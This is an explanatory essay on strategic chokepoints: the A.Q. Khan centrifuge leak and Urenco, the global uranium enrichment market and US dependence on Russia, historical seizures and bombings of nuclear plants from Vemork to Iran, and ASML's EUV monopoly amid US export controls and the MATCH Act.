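Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Delft and Leuven, joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO, a subcontractor of UCN, in May 1972. Within a week he was visiting the Almelo plant, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). He worked at FDO for about three years, including a short period as a translator at Almelo, and returned to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan built centrifuges from European designs and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

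The Dutch radio programme Argos (2004) obtained a secret government report from 1979, which concluded that A.Q. Khan had been in a position to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges. That probably included the 4M, the most modern model at the time of the report, although the usual account was that Khan had stolen outdated designs.

Under the partners' rules, citizens of other countries could see confidential information only with the Joint Committee's express agreement. Norman Lamont, a junior minister answering for the British government, told the Commons in December 1979 that nobody had asked the committee to clear A.Q. Khan (Hansard 1979). The Dutch also did not tell the committee that Khan had left for Pakistan, and they reported the apparent breach only long afterwards. The three governments had agreed on common security standards, but each applied them on its own territory, so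 Britain and West Germany had no direct way to check FDO.

A weapon state might not have kept its secrets any better. Tam Dalyell, the MP who had called the debate, began it by recalling Klaus Fuchs, Alan Nunn May and the Rosenbergs, who had all spied for the Soviet Union on the wartime bomb programme or its British and Canadian branches. Fuchs, the closest parallel, worked on the theory of gaseous diffusion in Britain and then New York before moving to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. He gave Soviet agents information from all three places. Secrets leaked from the American programme despite its army guards, censored mail and strict limits on what each scientist could know. The United States had no bomb until July 1945, but it was already protecting the programme as closely as any weapon state has since.

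Dalyell thought A.Q. Khan had arguably done more to endanger peace than all of those spies together. He may have been right, but the harm Khan did has little to do with why the Dutch failed to stop him. The size of the Netherlands doesn't explain why nobody sent the committee a clearance request. Its lack of nuclear weapons might have mattered indirectly, if officials saw centrifuges as civil technology and so guarded them less closely than military technology, but this is hard to show either way. Ruud Lubbers, economics minister when Khan left and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan free so that it could watch him. If so, American officials shared the mistake, but the claim rests largely on Lubbers's word.

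The evidence points to weak security in the supply chain, rather than the Netherlands' size or lack of nuclear weapons, as the cause of the leak. A business that builds thousands of centrifuges buys parts and research from outside firms, each of which has employees who see the drawings. West Germany had a similar leak in the late 1980s, when former employees of a German supplier to Urenco sold centrifuge designs to Iraq. West Germany also had no nuclear weapons, but it was not a small country. A weapon state that bought its centrifuges from private firms would have run much the same risk. Sharing the technology among three countries made leaks more damaging, because a lapse in one country exposed the secrets of all three.

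### Who enriches uranium now

Four companies, all wholly or mostly state-owned, do nearly all the world's enrichment. The shares below are rounded from estimates for 2022 by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. China has been expanding since then, so its share is probably higher now.

| Company | Where its plants are | Share of world capacity, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | Russia | About 44% |
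| Urenco | Netherlands, Britain, Germany, United States | About 29% |
| CNNC | China | About 14% |
| Orano | France | About 12% |

Urenco's capacity is spread fairly evenly across its four host countries, each with roughly 6 to 8 percent of the world total. Weapon states still host about 85 percent of all capacity, but the distribution among them has changed since 1960. The United States has fallen from a near monopoly outside the communist states to less than a tenth of the world total, all of it Urenco's.

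Almelo is more important than these figures indicate. Urenco and Orano jointly own the Enrichment Technology Company, which makes centrifuges there. France joined the arrangement through a further treaty in 2005 and replaced its diffusion plant with centrifuges. About 40 percent of world capacity therefore depends on technology that the Dutch government helps to control. A halt in deliveries would stop Urenco and Orano from expanding, but existing plants would keep running because centrifuges last for decades.

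### Buying from a rival

American reliance on Russian enrichment began with a 1993 disarmament agreement, under which Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sold it as reactor fuel. For much of the next twenty years, this supplied about half the fuel for American power reactors and reduced demand for enrichment at American plants. Deliveries ended in 2013, the year Paducah closed, but American utilities kept buying ordinary enrichment from Russia because it was cheap. In 2023 Russia still provided 27 percent of the enrichment they bought, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

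The United States banned imports of Russian oil within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but took more than two years to ban imports of Russian enriched uranium. President Biden signed the uranium ban in May 2024, and it took effect that August. The law lets the Energy Department grant waivers through 2027 to utilities that cannot find another supplier. In November 2024 Russia announced restrictions on sales to the United States, but its officials could still license individual shipments, and some deliveries continued.

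Neither government wanted a complete break, because Russia would have lost export income and the United States did not have enough enrichment capacity to replace Russian supply. Both sides also had time, because utilities order fuel years ahead and refuel only about every 18 months. The damage was greater for some new reactor designs, which need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent that only Russia sold commercially. In December 2022 TerraPower, an American reactor company, said that its first plant, in Wyoming, would be at least two years late because it could no longer count on Russian fuel.

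Russia's nuclear arsenal rules out taking its plants by force, but it doesn't seem to have added much to Russia's bargaining power. Korea and Taiwan had depended on their supplier for protection as well as fuel. The United States needed only fuel from Russia, and could replace it with enough money and several years. In the meantime it had no say over the terms, and its usual tools of ownership, export law and alliance pressure didn't work on a rival's plants.

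Europe had the same difficulty, even at Almelo. Urenco ended its own Russian contracts after the invasion of Ukraine. In February 2024, however, the Dutch nuclear regulator licensed a shipment of 24 cylinders of enriched uranium from Seversk in Siberia for further enrichment at Almelo, according to the WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues*. Laka, a Dutch anti-nuclear group, cites a local newspaper report that the uranium belonged to a French power-plant operator and that Urenco would have broken its contract by refusing it.

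The American rebuilding effort is bringing companies back to all three old enrichment sites. In January 2026 the Energy Department awarded $900 million each to Orano for a plant at Oak Ridge, to the start-up General Matter for one at Paducah, and to Centrus, the successor to the company that ran the government's old plants, for its site at Portsmouth. The awards total $2.7 billion, spread over ten years and tied to progress. None of the three is likely to produce on a large scale before the waivers run out. Urenco is closer because it is adding centrifuges to a working plant in New Mexico, where the first new ones started up in 2025.

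The United States cannot simply rely on Urenco to supply its warhead program. Urenco's New Mexico plant operates under the Treaty of Washington, an agreement with the three partners that Urenco (2017) describes as fully in line with the peaceful purpose of the Almelo treaty. American officials therefore look for other uranium to fuel the reactors that make tritium, a gas that boosts the power of nuclear warheads and must be replaced as it decays. They have been using old stocks, which they expect to last into the 2040s. In September 2025 the agency responsible for the warheads hired BWX Technologies, an American engineering company, to build a pilot plant in Tennessee with American centrifuges.

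## Nuclear plants that were seized or bombed

No army has ever attacked the plant at Almelo. Germany captured a nuclear plant in Norway in 1940, Russia captured one in Ukraine in 2022, and the United States and Israel bombed several in Iran in 2025 and 2026. Germany and Russia got less out of the plants they captured than they might have hoped, and the bombing of Iran left uranium and know-how that could outlast the buildings. None of the three host countries had nuclear weapons, but this is weaker evidence than it first appears that such weapons keep a plant safe.

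### Why Germany needed Norwegian heavy water

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons, so the options were very pure graphite or heavy water, which contains deuterium, a hydrogen isotope about twice as heavy as the common one. With either material, a country could make plutonium in a reactor without needing an enrichment plant.

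For decades, the physicist Walther Bothe was blamed for Germany's choice of heavy water over graphite. In January 1941 he and Peter Jensen tested graphite and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German programme, said in 1967 that Bothe's result was wrong because air got between the graphite blocks, and the nitrogen in air absorbs neutrons. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, also attributes Germany's dependence on Norwegian heavy water to "Bothe's error". *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) rejects this story, based on technical analyses of American and German graphite. American manufacturers had very pure petroleum coke and German ones did not, so Bothe was right about the graphite he could get. If so, Germany's problem was a shortage of clean raw material, which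 a better experiment would not have solved.

Heavy water was scarce because concentrating it by electrolysis took a huge amount of electricity. Only about one in 6,400 hydrogen atoms in ordinary water is deuterium. When an electric current splits water, the light hydrogen comes off slightly faster, so deuterium builds up in what remains. The Norwegian company Norsk Hydro was already splitting water on a large scale to make hydrogen for fertiliser at Vemork, a hydroelectric station in Telemark. In 1933 the chemists Leif Tronstad and Jomar Brun proposed making heavy water from the leftover water, and production began in 1935. No other plant in Europe made it in quantity. German chemists worked on ways to produce it in Germany, but none of their methods reached industrial scale before the war ended.

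### The French took the stock and the Germans took the plant

At the beginning of 1940, Vemork could make about 10 kilograms of heavy water a month. IG Farben, a German chemical company that owned part of Norsk Hydro, asked for 100. The French government sent agents to get the existing stock first, and in March Norsk Hydro's general director, Axel Aubert, lent France all 185 kilograms for the duration of the war. The agents flew the heavy water to Scotland and then took it to France. When France fell in June, the physicists Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski sailed with it from Bordeaux to England and continued their reactor experiments in Cambridge.

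German troops invaded Norway in April 1940 and captured the Vemork plant intact in early May, but it had no heavy water in stock. They had Norsk Hydro enlarge the plant, and by 1942 it was making around 100 kilograms of heavy water a month. A working reactor needed about five tonnes, or roughly four years of output at that rate.

The two chemists who had created the plant escaped to Britain, Tronstad in 1941 and Brun in 1942, and both helped plan the attacks on it.

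### Sabotage, bombing and a ferry

Britain's first attempt to sabotage the Vemork heavy water plant failed in November 1942, when two gliders carrying army engineers crashed in southern Norway, along with one of the bombers towing them. The Gestapo executed the survivors, bringing the dead to 41. The failure alerted the Germans, who added mines, floodlights and guards.

On the night of 27 February 1943, a small party of Norwegian commandos got round the defences of the Vemork heavy-water plant in Norway by climbing down into the ravine below it and up the other side. A few of them entered the basement through a cable tunnel, put explosives on the heavy-water cells and escaped. They destroyed the cells and about 500 kilograms of heavy water, and nobody died. The Germans lost several months' output, but they had repaired the plant by April and it was soon producing again.

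British planners thought a second commando raid would be extremely difficult, so the Allies turned to bombing. On 16 November 1943, about 140 American bombers dropped more than 700 bombs on the area. Most missed, and about 20 civilians died. The bombs damaged the power station and the hydrogen plant, but the heavy-water cells in the basement largely survived. Production ended because the Germans then decided to move it, along with the heavy water, to Germany. Vemork also made explosives, which the Germans needed more than heavy water, and according to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, they made the decision mostly because they feared that further raids would endanger that work.

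The remaining heavy water left Vemork by rail in February 1944 and had to cross Lake Tinn on a ferry, the *Hydro*. Norwegian saboteurs hid a time bomb in the hull, and the ferry sank in deep water on 20 February. Eighteen people died, most of them Norwegian. The drums on board held heavy water at very different concentrations, equivalent to about half a tonne in pure form.

Without these attacks, Germany would probably have had a working reactor but not a bomb. The German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and the programme stayed small. In early 1945 physicists at Haigerloch in south-west Germany built a last experimental reactor with about 1.5 tonnes of heavy water, but it did not reach a sustained chain reaction. More heavy water might have got it working. To make a weapon, Germany would still have needed a much larger reactor, a reprocessing plant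 and several more years.

### Oranienburg: bombing a plant before an ally arrived

The Auergesellschaft company refined uranium for the German nuclear programme at Oranienburg, just north of Berlin, in the zone that the Allies had agreed the Soviet Union would occupy. By March 1945 the Soviet army was on the Oder, about 60 kilometres from Berlin. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, saw no chance of getting his own teams to the plant first and asked for an air attack. On 15 March more than 600 American bombers wrecked much of the plant to keep the Soviet Union, then still an American ally, from capturing it.

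Soviet search teams still packed up the company's usable equipment and sent it east. They also found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in eastern Germany, and Soviet officials later acknowledged that captured uranium had saved their programme at least a year. Nikolaus Riehl, the company's scientific director, and Günter Wirths, an expert on making very pure uranium metal, went to the Soviet Union with their colleagues. They worked at a plant in Elektrostal, near Moscow, which supplied uranium for the first Soviet reactor. In 1949, the year of the first Soviet bomb test, Riehl received the Stalin Prize and became a Hero of Socialist Labour.

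The Americans had more success where they could reach the material by road. In April 1945 an American and British team reached a depot at Stassfurt, also in the future Soviet zone, and removed about 1,100 tonnes of uranium ore before the Soviets arrived. They then detained Heisenberg and other leading German physicists, who spent the second half of the year under guard in an English country house.

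An invader can therefore capture the stock, the plant or the experts without getting the other two. Stock is easy to move, but it runs out. A plant can keep producing for years if it has power, supplies and people who know how to run it, but it stays where the enemy can find it. Experts can rebuild what an army has lost, as Riehl's group did at Elektrostal, but they can leave before the army comes. An invader in Taiwan would face the same problem with fabs, which depend heavily on staff and imported supplies.

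### Zaporizhzhia: a captured plant that produces nothing

In March 2022 Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Its six reactors had supplied about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity. Russia got the reactors, the fuel inside them and most of the workforce, and handed the station to a subsidiary of Rosatom. The seizure is the best recent example of an army capturing a complicated plant in working order, although Zaporizhzhia is an ordinary power station and not a chokepoint for bomb material.

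The last reactor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant stopped supplying the grid in September 2022. In late November 2026 the plant was still producing no electricity but needed power to keep its nuclear fuel cool, according to *AIEA colaborează cu Rusia și Ucraina pentru un armistițiu* (2026), a report by the Romanian news outlet Mediafax. On 25 November its last working external power line failed, and the plant fell back on emergency diesel generators for the 28th time in the war. *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, adds that the operators saved diesel by shutting down two of the four generators that had started and by turning off the heating in freezing weather.

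Most of the damage that matters to the Zaporizhzhia plant is outside the site. The main high-voltage line had been out since March 2026. Crews repaired it in June under a local ceasefire, after months of negotiation and mine clearance (Eruygur, 2026, *IAEA says key power line at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant repaired*). They couldn't switch it on because fighting had badly damaged a substation more than 100 kilometres away. The plant also lost its main source of cooling water in June 2023, when the Kakhovka dam downstream collapsed. Many experienced workers have left. In 2023 the US Energy Department, citing export law, warned Rosatom that it had no right to handle the American nuclear technology at the plant, but the warning had no visible effect.

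Russia has still gained from the capture, because Ukraine has lost the station's electricity and the station has become something to bargain over. A peace plan reported in late 2025 would have restarted it under IAEA supervision and split the output equally between the two countries, according to *Grossi on third restart of ZNPP*, from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET. President Zelensky rejected an American proposal to divide the station three ways, calling it unfair.

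Location explains much of the difference between Zaporizhzhia and Vemork. Zaporizhzhia is on the front line, where Ukraine can reach its power lines and will not help to run it. Vemork was far behind German lines and produced heavy water for the occupiers for more than three years. If the war ends with Zaporizhzhia in Russian hands, the plant may yet generate electricity for Russia.

### Why the United States did not bomb China's plants

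While China was building its first bomb, the United States planned attacks on the plants involved. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate over these plans from declassified papers. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable".

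Kennedy wanted Soviet help, since the Soviet Union had quarrelled with China. That July he had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, on acting against the Chinese programme or at least accepting American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and told Harriman that having the bomb would make China "more restrained". In September the Americans discussed a raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, who wanted to drop commandos on the Chinese plants. Thirteen years later, Chiang promised the Americans that Taiwan would not reprocess spent fuel. Kennedy doubted that aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could reach somewhere as remote as Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, without being shot down.

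By December the American military chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed so many flights that they proposed looking into a nuclear attack as well.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied the options in April 1964. He thought destroying China's nuclear plants would reduce the pressure on India and perhaps Japan to seek bombs of their own. But it would delay China by only four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia, and other governments would condemn an unprovoked attack. Johnson had already argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia, so he saw little reason to accept these risks.

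Johnson also warned that the United States might not know where all the targets were. The problem was worse than he realised. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium from what they took to be a reactor at Baotou. Johnson thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was "incomplete and possibly incompleteable", although it had started producing weapon-grade uranium that January. A raid that destroyed only Baotou would have left intact the plant that supplied the bomb's uranium.

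On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral" military action. They were still willing to act jointly with the Soviet Union, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador made it clear that his government already assumed China would have the bomb. Johnson also faced an election in November and was trying to keep China out of the Vietnam War. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

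### The strikes on Iran

Before it was bombed, Iran was already enriching uranium underground at Natanz and inside a mountain at Fordow, the kind of protection Robert Johnson expected China to seek after an attack. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States dropped its heaviest penetrating bombs on Fordow and Natanz and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Even the Fordow centrifuges that the bombs did not reach were probably badly damaged, because centrifuges spin too fast to withstand much vibration. The Media Line's *IAEA Says Iran's Fordo Site Likely Suffered Major Damage* (2025) quotes IAEA head Rafael Grossi as saying that nobody could yet fully assess the damage underground.

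More than a year later, inspectors still hadn't been inside. The table combines the IAEA's assessments in that report with those in *IAEA Disputes Iran Claim Nuclear Site Was Struck* (Reuters dispatch carried by Newsmax, 2026) and *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026).

| Site | Purpose | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, above ground | Enrichment | Destroyed in June 2025 |
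| Natanz, underground | Enrichment | At least badly damaged |
| Fordow | Enrichment inside a mountain | Probably extensive damage |
| Isfahan | Uranium conversion, and storage in tunnels | Conversion buildings hit; damage to tunnel entrances; contents unverified |
| Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant | New enrichment plant, declared on 12 June 2025 | Exact location and condition unknown; never inspected |

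The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. They seem to have mostly avoided the nuclear sites in the first days, although Iran claimed on 2 March that they had hit Natanz. Iranian media reported another strike there on 21 March, which Israel denied carrying out. The attackers also hit Isfahan again, according to Iran International's *Majority of Iran's highly enriched uranium likely still at Isfahan site* (2026).

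In October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair any of the damaged plants, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). That suggests the strikes had a longer effect than the February 1943 raid on Vemork, which was back in production within months. But the Germans could repair a plant in occupied territory, whereas Iran would be rebuilding under satellite surveillance and the threat of further strikes. The IAEA also can't rule out work at places it doesn't know about or can't enter. In November Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume while the American military threat remained, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

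Iran's stock of enriched uranium is a bigger worry than the buildings that were bombed. Before the June strikes, Iran had more than 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Nearly all the enrichment needed for weapons-grade uranium is already done, so a small hidden plant could do the rest. Grossi said in April 2026 that most of the material was probably still at Isfahan, but he had no way to check.

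American officials considered sending troops to Iran to seize the nuclear material. Grossi called this a "very challenging operation" in a CBS News interview, *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"* (2026). The soldiers would have had to fight their way in and dig out blocked tunnels, whereas the French agents of 1940 had needed only the owner's consent and a couple of aeroplanes.

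Israel also killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. In March 2026, Grossi still believed that Iran had the knowledge and industry to start again. Plants like these are hard to replace during a bombing campaign, but the experts and the uranium could survive it.

### Do nuclear weapons protect plants?

Every nuclear plant that an enemy has captured or wrecked was in a state without nuclear weapons. Besides the cases above, Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. American officials expected the bomb to protect a country in this way. A State Department study of October 1963, quoted by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, said that nuclear weapons would have "direct military value" for China in deterring attacks on its territory.

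Weapon states have also come under attack. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, but outside experts generally assume it has them and made the plutonium at its research centre near the town of Dimona. Iraq fired missiles towards Dimona in 1991. On 21 March 2026, hours after the reported strike on Natanz, Iranian missiles hit the towns of Dimona and Arad, injuring more than 100 people. Iranian state media named the research centre as the target, according to Ya Libnan's *Over 100 injured, 11 seriously, in Iranian missile strikes* (2026), though the centre is about 10 kilometres from Dimona and 30 from Arad. The Israeli foreign ministry accused Iran of targeting civilians (Business Today's *Iran strikes Israel's nuclear city*). The IAEA had no indication of damage to the centre.

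Iran may have missed the nuclear site or deliberately targeted the towns. Either way, Israel's presumed nuclear arsenal didn't stop Iran from firing at the area and publicly naming a nuclear site as the target. Iran could reasonably expect that Israel would not answer a conventional missile with a nuclear one. In November, *How renewed US-Israeli aggression against Iran could put Israeli nuclear infrastructure* (2026), an article by Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, again raised the prospect of missile strikes on Israeli nuclear sites if the attacks on Iran resumed.

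Although Russia has a far larger arsenal, Ukraine has sent drones against targets near Russian nuclear power stations. In August 2025, Russian forces shot down a drone that then damaged a transformer, and the operator of the Kursk station had to halve the output of one reactor.

Israel and the United States bombed plants in Iraq, Syria and Iran to stop those countries from getting the bomb. Once a state has nuclear weapons, destroying the plant that made the material doesn't take them away, so the main reason for attacking is gone. Plants in weapon states might therefore have escaped attack even if nobody feared nuclear retaliation. Most weapon states also have large conventional forces, and several have their plants deep inside big countries.

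The threat of conventional retaliation can also protect a plant. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared to bomb the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon in North Korea, which had enough plutonium for at most one or two bombs. American planners were confident they could destroy the plants, but feared that North Korea would start a war in which its artillery would devastate Seoul. The crisis ended in a negotiated freeze.

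China is the most useful comparison because its plants came under threat both before and after it had the bomb. The United States considered attacking them in 1963 and 1964, before China had the bomb, and decided against it. In August 1969, after China had tested atomic and hydrogen bombs, Chinese and Soviet troops were fighting on their border, and the Soviet Union threatened the plants but did not attack. China's bombs may have deterred it, but Burr and Richelson leave open whether the Soviet leaders ever meant to carry out the threat. Two decisions about one country are too few to show whether having the bomb protected the plants.

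Nuclear weapons probably protect a plant better against capture than against bombing. To hold a plant, an army has to occupy territory, and a government is more likely to risk nuclear war over an invasion than over a single damaged building. Even so, Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 without provoking a nuclear response, although they never reached the region's nuclear power station.

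India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites covered every January since 1992, and did not stop when both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

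## ASML: a Dutch monopoly under American pressure

ASML assembles its EUV scanners at Veldhoven, in the south of the Netherlands, about 130 kilometres from Almelo. Invasion is a remote risk because an invader would have to fight through NATO to get there. ASML's difficulties are that the United States wants the Dutch to sell less to China, China can retaliate if they agree, and former ASML engineers have helped China build a prototype EUV scanner.

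### How the machine makes and steers its light

Ordinary lamps and lasers can't produce strong light at 13.5 nanometres, so ASML makes it from hot tin. A nozzle shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber, each roughly a third as wide as a hair. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A far stronger pulse then heats the tin to more than 200,000 degrees Celsius and turns it into plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost many of their electrons. The plasma gives off much of its light close to the wavelength chipmakers need.

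A bowl-shaped mirror focuses the light through a small opening into the rest of the machine, while flowing hydrogen keeps tin from coating the mirror. More mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the mask, a reflective plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Six final mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto a wafer, the silicon disc that the chips are made on. The mask and wafer move in sync so that a narrow band of light prints the whole pattern, and the wafer then moves into position for the next copy.

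The mirrors have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, because polished metal would absorb most of the light. The faint reflections from the layers reinforce one another, but each mirror still reflects only about 70 percent of the light, and less than 3 percent remains after ten reflections. A laser averaging over 20 kilowatts yields about 250 watts of usable light at the opening, and only a few watts reach the wafer. The machine's speed depends largely on the power of the source. With 250 watts, ASML's scanners print about 125 wafers an hour, and a fab that has paid well over €100 million for a scanner needs that speed to make money.

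### Why only one company sells them

Japanese and American researchers showed in the 1980s that mirrors of this kind could print patterns. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers began paying US national laboratories to develop the technique. American officials let ASML join in 1999, after it promised to do some of its research and buying in the United States. They were unwilling to share the work with Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that then led the lithography market. Both worked on EUV in Japan and eventually gave up.

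ASML shipped its first EUV research machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in mass production until about 2019. While the technology was still in development, in 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to buy a combined 23 percent of the company and put €1.38 billion into its research. Their money helped create a monopoly, but without it they might have had no EUV machines at all. ASML sold 44 EUV scanners in 2024, so a second supplier would have to spend many billions to compete for a few dozen orders a year.

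ASML couldn't build the scanner alone either. The light source comes from San Diego, where the American company Cymer was developing it when ASML bought the company in 2013. Trumpf, a German company near Stuttgart, builds the laser that hits the tin. Zeiss makes the mirrors at Oberkochen in southern Germany, and nobody else makes them to the same standard.

The United States can block exports of the San Diego parts, or allow them only on conditions about where the finished machine may go. The German government has less control, despite the importance of the German parts. It licenses exports that leave the European Union, but EU law lets most goods of this kind go to another member state without a licence, especially if the buyer will build them into something else. To stop a Dutch sale, Germany would probably have to persuade the Dutch rather than withhold mirrors.

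### What the Dutch have stopped selling to China

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the export of one EUV scanner to China, reportedly to SMIC. The machine had too little American content for the United States to block the sale under its own rules, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch let the licence lapse in 2019, and no EUV scanner has gone to China since.

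China could still buy ASML's earlier machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, immersion scanners, have a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that the water helps to focus the light and so allows smaller patterns. By printing one layer in several passes, a fab can make lines finer than the machine was built for. SMIC makes its 7 nm chips this way.

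In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of its own chipmaking tools to China and began pressing its allies to do the same. American, Japanese and Dutch officials reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but never published it. Each government then wrote its own rules. Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch rules on 1 September. The Dutch rules required a licence to export immersion scanners from the NXT:2000i model upwards, without naming China. ASML already had licences for deliveries until the end of the year, but the Dutch government withdrew part of one shortly before it expired, after American officials had asked ASML to cancel some shipments.

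The Dutch rules did not cover two slightly older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and in October 2023 the United States decided to impose its own controls on shipments of them to advanced Chinese fabs. For almost a year ASML needed an American licence for those shipments. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its rules to both models and took over the licensing. It presented the change as a way for the Netherlands to keep making its own decisions about Dutch exports. The machines remained under export control, as the United States had wanted.

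### When the United States can act alone

The foreign direct product rule is one of four ways American law can apply to a sale by ASML. It had little to do with the sale that fell through in 2019. The Trump administration first used the rule against Huawei in 2020, and later administrations extended it to chipmaking machines.

| American rule | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on American exports | Parts, software and technical data from the United States, including those from San Diego | Applies to the finished scanner only through conditions on how ASML uses the part |
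| Minimum-content rule | Foreign machines with more than 25 percent controlled American content by value, or any at all for some DUV models going to advanced fabs | The zero threshold does not apply if the machine's home country controls it too |
| Foreign direct product rule | Foreign machines made with American technology, or containing chips made with it, on their way to China or to listed companies | Exempts the Netherlands, Japan and some other allies |
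| Rule on "US persons" | American citizens, residents and companies that help advanced Chinese fabs | Does not cover ASML's other staff |

The third rule is potentially the broadest. An ASML scanner contains many ordinary chips, and nearly all chips come from factories that use some American equipment or design software. When the United States extended the rule to chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted allies that had similar controls or might adopt them. The Dutch decide on most DUV sales because American officials have left the decision to them.

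Even without the exemption, the United States could not cancel a Dutch licence. It could fine ASML, hold back parts or shut the company out of American business if ASML shipped a machine to China without American permission. Carrying out these threats would also hurt the United States, because the new American fabs of TSMC, Samsung and Intel need ASML's scanners as much as ASML needs its San Diego operations. The United States could buy older types of machine from Nikon, but it has no other supplier for EUV.

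### The MATCH Act

Congress is now close to taking the decision away from officials. The MATCH Act reached the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the two parts of the bill as introduced. The first would ban sales of immersion DUV scanners anywhere in China. The second would ban supplying new machines, spare parts and technical support to five Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC) and all their subsidiaries.

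The committee worked from a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It gives American agencies 90 days to list the machines and fabs that matter and 240 days to certify that every allied supplier has equivalent controls. If they can't, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to the ally's exports. These would cover any machine with any American content or a chip made with American technology. The department could lift its controls once the ally complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules. The arrangement would expire after five years. The Senate version sets a deadline of 150 days, which officials could extend once by up to 90 days.

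Supporters attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that by early December congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairmen had all agreed to include it in the final text. Congress had not yet voted on that text. A late change helps ASML by letting it maintain restricted machines in China with American permission, which earlier drafts would have barred it from doing. How much this helps depends on how readily the Commerce Department grants permission. The House text of April also required only a licence, but officials would have started from a presumption of refusal.

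The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November and called its reach into Dutch law "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said, "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven." The European Commission also wants the bill dropped. In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). Prime Minister Rob Jetten said he would raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

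Servicing matters more than new sales because China has already bought so much. Chinese companies' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, and their fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of these machines for three years of expansion. But scanners drift out of adjustment, and without ASML's engineers, Chinese fabs' output of usable chips would decline within 12 to 18 months. American toolmakers are not allowed to service advanced Chinese fabs, but Dutch and Japanese companies still are. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this difference a major gap in the controls.

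A ban on servicing could also backfire. A pseudonymous lithography veteran cited by Hindustan Times expects the abandoned machines to end up with Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to build its own. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban would cost the company 14 to 15 percent of its revenue. China's share of that revenue had already fallen from a third in 2025 to 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026, so ASML could survive the loss, though it would have less to spend on research.

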